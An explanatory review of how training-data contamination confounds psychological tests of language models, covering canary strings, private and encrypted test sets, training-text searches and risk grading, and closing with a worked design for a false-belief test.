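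At that rate, repetition alone can't explain much of the gap that Bialek and Pennycook found. On a three-question test, the difference between 34% and 55% is 0.63 of a question, which would take about 26 exposures to produce. Most of their experienced participants who gave a number had seen the test one to three times. It is more likely that the experienced participants differed from the others in other ways, or had had the answers explained to them.

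*Upon Repeated Reflection* (2019), which reports three studies with 3,660 participants, found that how long people had belonged to Mechanical Turk affected their answers to the bat-and-ball question and to questions that only resembled it. Writing a new version of a question may therefore not remove the effect of experience, even for people.

Exposure may undermine a test more for language models than for people, for several reasons. The first is that study participants usually see the question without the answer, whereas a model's training text often contains both, many times over. The closest human equivalent is someone who learned the solution from a book or a class. Bialek and Pennycook didn't ask where people had seen the questions, and they warn that this kind of exposure might matter more.

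Bialek and Pennycook studied differences between people. If exposure to a test raises most people's scores a little, or helps reflective people most, their ranking barely changes and the test can still predict other things. But claims about language models are often about the score itself, for example that a model does better than students. Bialek and Pennycook warn that comparisons between groups can mislead if one group has more experience of the test, and they advise researchers to account for this.

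Even if the correlation held up across models, it would be less reassuring than it is for people. Larger models tend to remember more of their training text and to reason better, so their scores on familiar and unfamiliar tests would rise together even if the familiar scores came mostly from memory. The other measures may also have been in the training text. Bialek and Pennycook suggest a mild version of this problem in people, since those who had seen the bat-and-ball question may also have seen the other reasoning problems that researchers often use with it. A model trained on the psychology literature has very likely seen both.

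## How can a model be given a test it has not seen?

The obvious remedy for contamination is to write new items. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* (Trott, Michaelov and colleagues, 2026) recommends this by default. A model can't have memorized the wording of a story written after its training ended.

Trott, Michaelov and colleagues mention two drawbacks of writing new test items. New items prevent only verbatim contamination, where the test matches the training text word for word. They also take time to prepare, because researchers may have to try them on people first to check that nothing else about the wording affects the answers.

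### New stories, old plots

A model can do well on a new story by reusing a plot from its training text. De Haan and colleagues accept that this might explain the models' nearly perfect results on their three Sally-Anne stories, which all have the same structure.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues provide some of the best evidence of this problem. They tested OLMo 2 on the 192 passages about characters such as Sean, which they had not found in its training text. The largest OLMo 2 model, before fine-tuning, gave these shares of correct answers:

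| | "Sean thinks the book is in the ..." | "Sean goes to get the book from the ..." |
|---|---|---|
| Sean did not see the move (false belief) | 97.9% | 83.3% |
| Sean saw the move (true belief) | 35.4% | 75.0% |

With the "thinks" ending, the model named the original place 97.9% of the time when Sean had not seen the move and 64.6% of the time when he had, a difference of only 33 percentage points. With "goes to get", the rates were 83.3% and 25.0%, a difference of 58 points. The nearly perfect score on these unseen stories therefore came from the ending where Sean's knowledge affected the model's answers less.

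Kouwenhoven and colleagues suspect that the usual plot and the word "thinks" both contribute to this. They suggest that testing their suspicion would require training a model on text without any stories of the Sally-Anne type.

### Items generated by a program

A program can produce thousands of test items by filling a template with new numbers or names. In *Machine Psychology*, Hagendorff and colleagues describe such tests as inherently less susceptible to contamination. After finding their 12 vignettes hard to interpret, Binz and Schulz gave GPT-3 four more complex tasks. They made the stronger claim that these problems could not have been in its training text, because a program generated the prompts.

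That doesn't follow for Binz and Schulz's gambling task, which had more than 13,000 choices between two gambles. A program put the gambles into words, but the gambles came from a published dataset. Suppose one option is a 50% chance of $40 and the other is $15 for certain. The first is worth 0.5 × $40 = $20 on average, so a player who takes the $15 has a *regret* of $5. To look for human biases, Binz and Schulz also repeated Kahneman and Tversky's original analysis, which compares answers to pairs of problems that textbooks have reprinted for decades.

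Memory probably didn't help GPT-3 much here. It chose worse than people did and showed only three of the six biases. A model that repeated the textbook account should have shown all six. The use of a program is not itself evidence against memory.

Another of the four tasks better supports the use of generation. In the *horizon task*, a player chooses repeatedly between two options with variable rewards, trying to earn as much as possible. Remembering an earlier game doesn't help, because the rewards are different each time. Earlier research suggests that people deliberately try the option they know less about when they have enough turns left to benefit. GPT-3 did about as well as people in short games but showed no sign of this strategy, so it was not reproducing the published finding.

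Generated items can also be flawed. Ivanova warns against relying too heavily on items from programs or online workers, and cites examples from WinoGrande, a set of thousands of sentences written by online workers. Some contain errors such as "more brighter color", and others assume that anyone good at maths is likely to be a professor. If a language model writes the items, they may resemble its own training text, which could make them easier for it. Once researchers publish the generating program, a developer can also use it to produce unlimited practice questions.

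### Studies published after the cutoff

Researchers can also use studies that came out after a model's training cutoff, as Vivalt did in economics. These are real experiments, and the model can't have read their human results.

A new study may still use old materials, as when a 2026 paper reports new answers to a questionnaire from the 1990s. *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners* (Huang, Liu and Yang, 2026), a review of creativity research, therefore recommends tasks whose prompts and other materials are newer than the model's training cutoff.

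Publication dates can also mislead, because a preprint, conference talk or registered plan may put a study online long before a journal publishes it. A company's announced cutoff may apply only to the main training, and the fine-tuning data may include newer text. If the model can search the web, the cutoff offers no protection.

### Private test sets and marker strings

A researcher can keep the items secret and publish only the scores. This works best with a model that runs on the researcher's own computer. With a closed model, the company receives every question and could train the model to answer them differently. Human participants can also leak items, for example by pasting them into a chatbot.

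Keeping a test secret also keeps other people from finding mistakes in it. For example, the Leiden flower story never mentions Adu looking around the room, and other people can see this only because de Haan and colleagues printed the story.

As a compromise, test makers can publish a random half of the items and keep the rest secret. Suppose the test has 200 items, and a later model gets 95% of the published half right but only 80% of the secret half. Chance is unlikely to produce a gap that large, so exposure is the best explanation. But the absence of a gap would not show that exposure had no effect. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on half of a benchmark, its score on the other half rose about as much, so comparing the halves would have missed the effect.

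For items that do go online, researchers can put a *marker string* (or canary string), a long random sequence, in every file of a test. Developers can then search for the marker and leave those files out of the training text. BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tests for language models, has one.

The marker works only if developers look for it, and only on copies that include it. Someone who quotes a single question in a blog post will normally leave it out. OpenAI reported in 2023 that parts of BIG-bench had accidentally entered GPT-4's training text. The marker can at least help reveal such accidents. Nobody can guess a long random string, so a model that completes the marker must have trained on a page that contained it, though not necessarily on the test questions.

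Encryption gives stronger protection. Ivanova refers researchers to a 2023 paper by Alon Jacovi and colleagues, "Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text", which recommends encrypting public test files. A program that collects web pages may still save an encrypted file, but a model can't learn the questions from it. Encryption prevents accidental training on the test, but anyone with the key can still decrypt the file and train a model on it.

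### Searching the training text

If a model's developers publish its training text, researchers can search it for the test items. Kouwenhoven and colleagues' search shows how hard it is to do this completely.

They compared the 192 passages word for word with the fine-tuning data, about 437,000 examples for OLMo 2 and 3 million for OLMo 3. This took 45 minutes and produced no matches. For the much larger main training text, they ruled out sources that seemed unlikely to contain the stories, such as Wikipedia, computer code and academic papers. They then searched the collection's web pages for the addresses where the stories were stored. They found seven such pages, but none of the saved copies contained the stories, because the site needs JavaScript to display them and the crawler had saved the pages without it.

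The stories were probably absent from the training text or very rare in it, which is enough to make word-for-word memory an unlikely explanation of the scores. Kouwenhoven and colleagues go too far in saying they are certain that the stories were absent. Academic papers quote test items, and their own appendix includes one of these stories. Their search would also have missed a copy at any other address.

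The search also can't show whether the stories were in the training text of closed models.

### How new items become old

Each of these remedies becomes less reliable as the items spread. Kosinski's stories were new when he tested GPT-3.5, but by the time he tested GPT-4, they were public, and so were Ullman's changes to them. Ivanova considered GPT-4's good results uninformative for this reason. Although nobody had shown that GPT-4 was trained on the stories, people outside OpenAI could not rule it out.

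The same thing happened to Ullman's altered stories, which De Haan and colleagues had to replace. They then printed their replacements in an appendix, so anyone who repeats the study with a later model will have to write another set.

Researchers have good reasons to reuse test items, since writing new ones is slow and old ones come with human results for comparison. At least three papers from 2026 used the 2022 stories about Sean and others. One of them, *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, follows models through their training and lists its reliance on these public stories as a limitation, since other kinds of false-belief story might give different results. Each study that reuses the stories also tends to put a few more examples online.

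Items can stay usable for years, though. OLMo 3 came out about three years after these stories, and the search still found no copies. How long an item stays usable depends largely on how famous it becomes and whether crawlers can read its page.

### Where the guidance differs

Researchers generally recommend new items but differ on how new they must be. Hagendorff and colleagues allow a test to keep the structure of a published task if it has new wording, characters, order and actions. Ivanova is more cautious about small changes. If "prize" replaces "trophy" in the sentence about the suitcase, a model may still find the answer by association. Trott, Michaelov and colleagues leave open how different an item must be before a correct answer counts as generalization.

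Ivanova's caution seems right for a famous test, because OLMo 2 did well on false-belief stories but still predicted that Sean would be wrong when he was right. She proposes using varied tasks, since a model that passes 20 theory-of-mind tasks with different content and structure is a better candidate for having theory of mind than one that passes a single task. Hagendorff and colleagues also recommend many varied prompts, partly because small changes in wording can alter a model's answers.

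Researchers disagree more sharply about closed models. Hagendorff and colleagues see it as an advantage that behavioural experiments work on models whose internal workings are secret. Ivanova sees a case for not testing closed models at all, because researchers cannot check the training text and the company may change the model between tests. But people use these models, so Ivanova suggests separating basic studies of machine cognition, which should favour open models, from practical studies of what a product can do.

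Trott, Michaelov and colleagues also prefer open models and advise anyone who uses a closed one to test an open one too. They use models to estimate how much of a human result the statistics of language could explain, and contamination causes a different error in this kind of research. In the 2022 false-belief study, GPT-3's probabilities and the wording of the stories together explained about 33% of the variation in people's answers across passages. Adding what the character knew raised this to about 66%. If GPT-3 had memorized the stories, the 33% figure could have been too high, and researchers might have underestimated what people contribute beyond language statistics.

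Huang and colleagues reject a single pass-or-fail check for contamination. They want researchers to assess the risk separately for each use of a model, such as producing ideas, serving as a theory of human creativity or scoring people's answers. This makes sense, because having learned a test's scoring rules could be an unfair advantage for a model that takes the test but a help to one that marks it. They propose three grades:

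| Risk | Training text | Test items |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documented | Newer than the training cutoff |
| Moderate | Documented | Older than the cutoff |
| High | Undisclosed | Any |

Huang and colleagues review a study in which GPT-4 outscored 151 people on creativity tasks such as thinking of unusual uses for an object. The tasks are older than GPT-4 and its training text is secret, so there is a high risk that it had seen them in training. Huang and colleagues keep the result but treat the size of GPT-4's advantage as an upper limit.

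Grading the risk is more useful than discarding every result from a closed model, but these grades are too coarse. A story written yesterday and the Sally-Anne story would both count as high risk for GPT-4, although it can't have memorized the first and has almost certainly learned the second. Reporting the age of the items separately from the secrecy of the training text would be better.

Huang and colleagues also recommend registering the analysis in advance and keeping a shared list of tests known to be in training text. Registration stops researchers from picking the items that suit their conclusion after seeing the model's answers, but it can't prevent a model from having seen the test.

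### A false-belief test from start to finish

A researcher who wants to know whether a model can track beliefs could combine several of these remedies. The test would have five kinds of story:

| Version | Example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Classic | Sally leaves her marble in the basket. While she is away, Anne moves it to the box. Where will Sally look? | Basket |
| Reworded | Priya leaves a key in a drawer. While she is away, Tom moves it to a shelf. Where will Priya look? | Drawer |
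| Altered | Sally watches through the window as Anne moves the marble to the box. Where will Sally look? | Box |
| Invented, false belief | Omar has heard that his guest can't eat nuts. While he is in the garden, she tells his sister that nuts are fine but she can't eat fish. Nobody tells Omar. Will he cook her the fish curry or the nut roast? | Fish curry |
| Invented, true belief | The same, except that Omar is in the kitchen and hears her. | Nut roast |

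The invented stories need varied plots, with no hidden objects and without the word "thinks" in the question. Otherwise a model could answer them with what it has learned from the Sally-Anne test.

People should answer every story before any model does. The researcher decides beforehand what share of them, for example 80%, must give the intended answer for a story to stay in the test. This would catch problems like the one in the Leiden flower story.

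Models and people should also get the same instructions. Ivanova describes a grammar study in which people got instructions, 40 practice trials and feedback, while the models got only the sentences and did badly. Another researcher later gave a different model some example sentences first, and it did better than the people.

If a test asks for ratings instead of right answers, a second group of people shows how closely a model could reasonably match the first group's ratings. Wu and colleagues repeated 15 of the CogGym experiments with 521 new participants, whose average answers matched the original ones with an R² of 0.84. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.62. An R² of 1 would be an unfair target for a model, since even the new participants didn't reach it.

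With web search turned off, the researcher gives the model each story in a new conversation, so that the model can't use one story to work out the purpose of the next. The researcher tests models on their own computer first and closed models last, because the items are no longer secret once a company has received them.

**Source recognition.** In a separate session, the researcher shows the model each story again and asks where it comes from. Asking in the same conversation could change its answers to the test, as naming Asch's experiment changed gpt-oss-120B's answers. The invented stories have no published source, so the model's responses to them show how readily it guesses.

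The main patterns would mean:

| Classic | Reworded | Altered | Invented | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Both unreliable | The model repeats a published answer |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Right only when Omar is in the garden | It expects characters to be mistaken |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right only when Omar is in the kitchen | It goes by the facts and ignores beliefs |
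| Right | Right | Right | Both unreliable | It can track beliefs about moved objects but not much else |
| Right | Right | Right | Both right | It can track beliefs in unfamiliar stories |

Checking whether the model recognizes the source helps most with the first pattern. If the model also names the study behind the classic story, memory becomes an even more likely explanation. Recognition hardly matters with the last pattern, because the model can't work out what Omar will cook from knowing about the Sally-Anne test.

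The more stories a test has, the smaller the difference in scores needed to make chance an unlikely explanation. Two scores near 80% have to differ by about 18 percentage points with 40 stories of each kind, but only 8 points with 200. There are only a few classic stories, so comparing the altered and invented versions will usually be more reliable than comparing either with the classics.

After the study, the researcher publishes a random half of the invented pairs, encrypted and tagged with a marker string, and keeps the rest for the next model. That model should also be tested on newly written pairs with different plots. If it does well on both halves of the old set but badly on the new pairs, it has probably learned the old plots.
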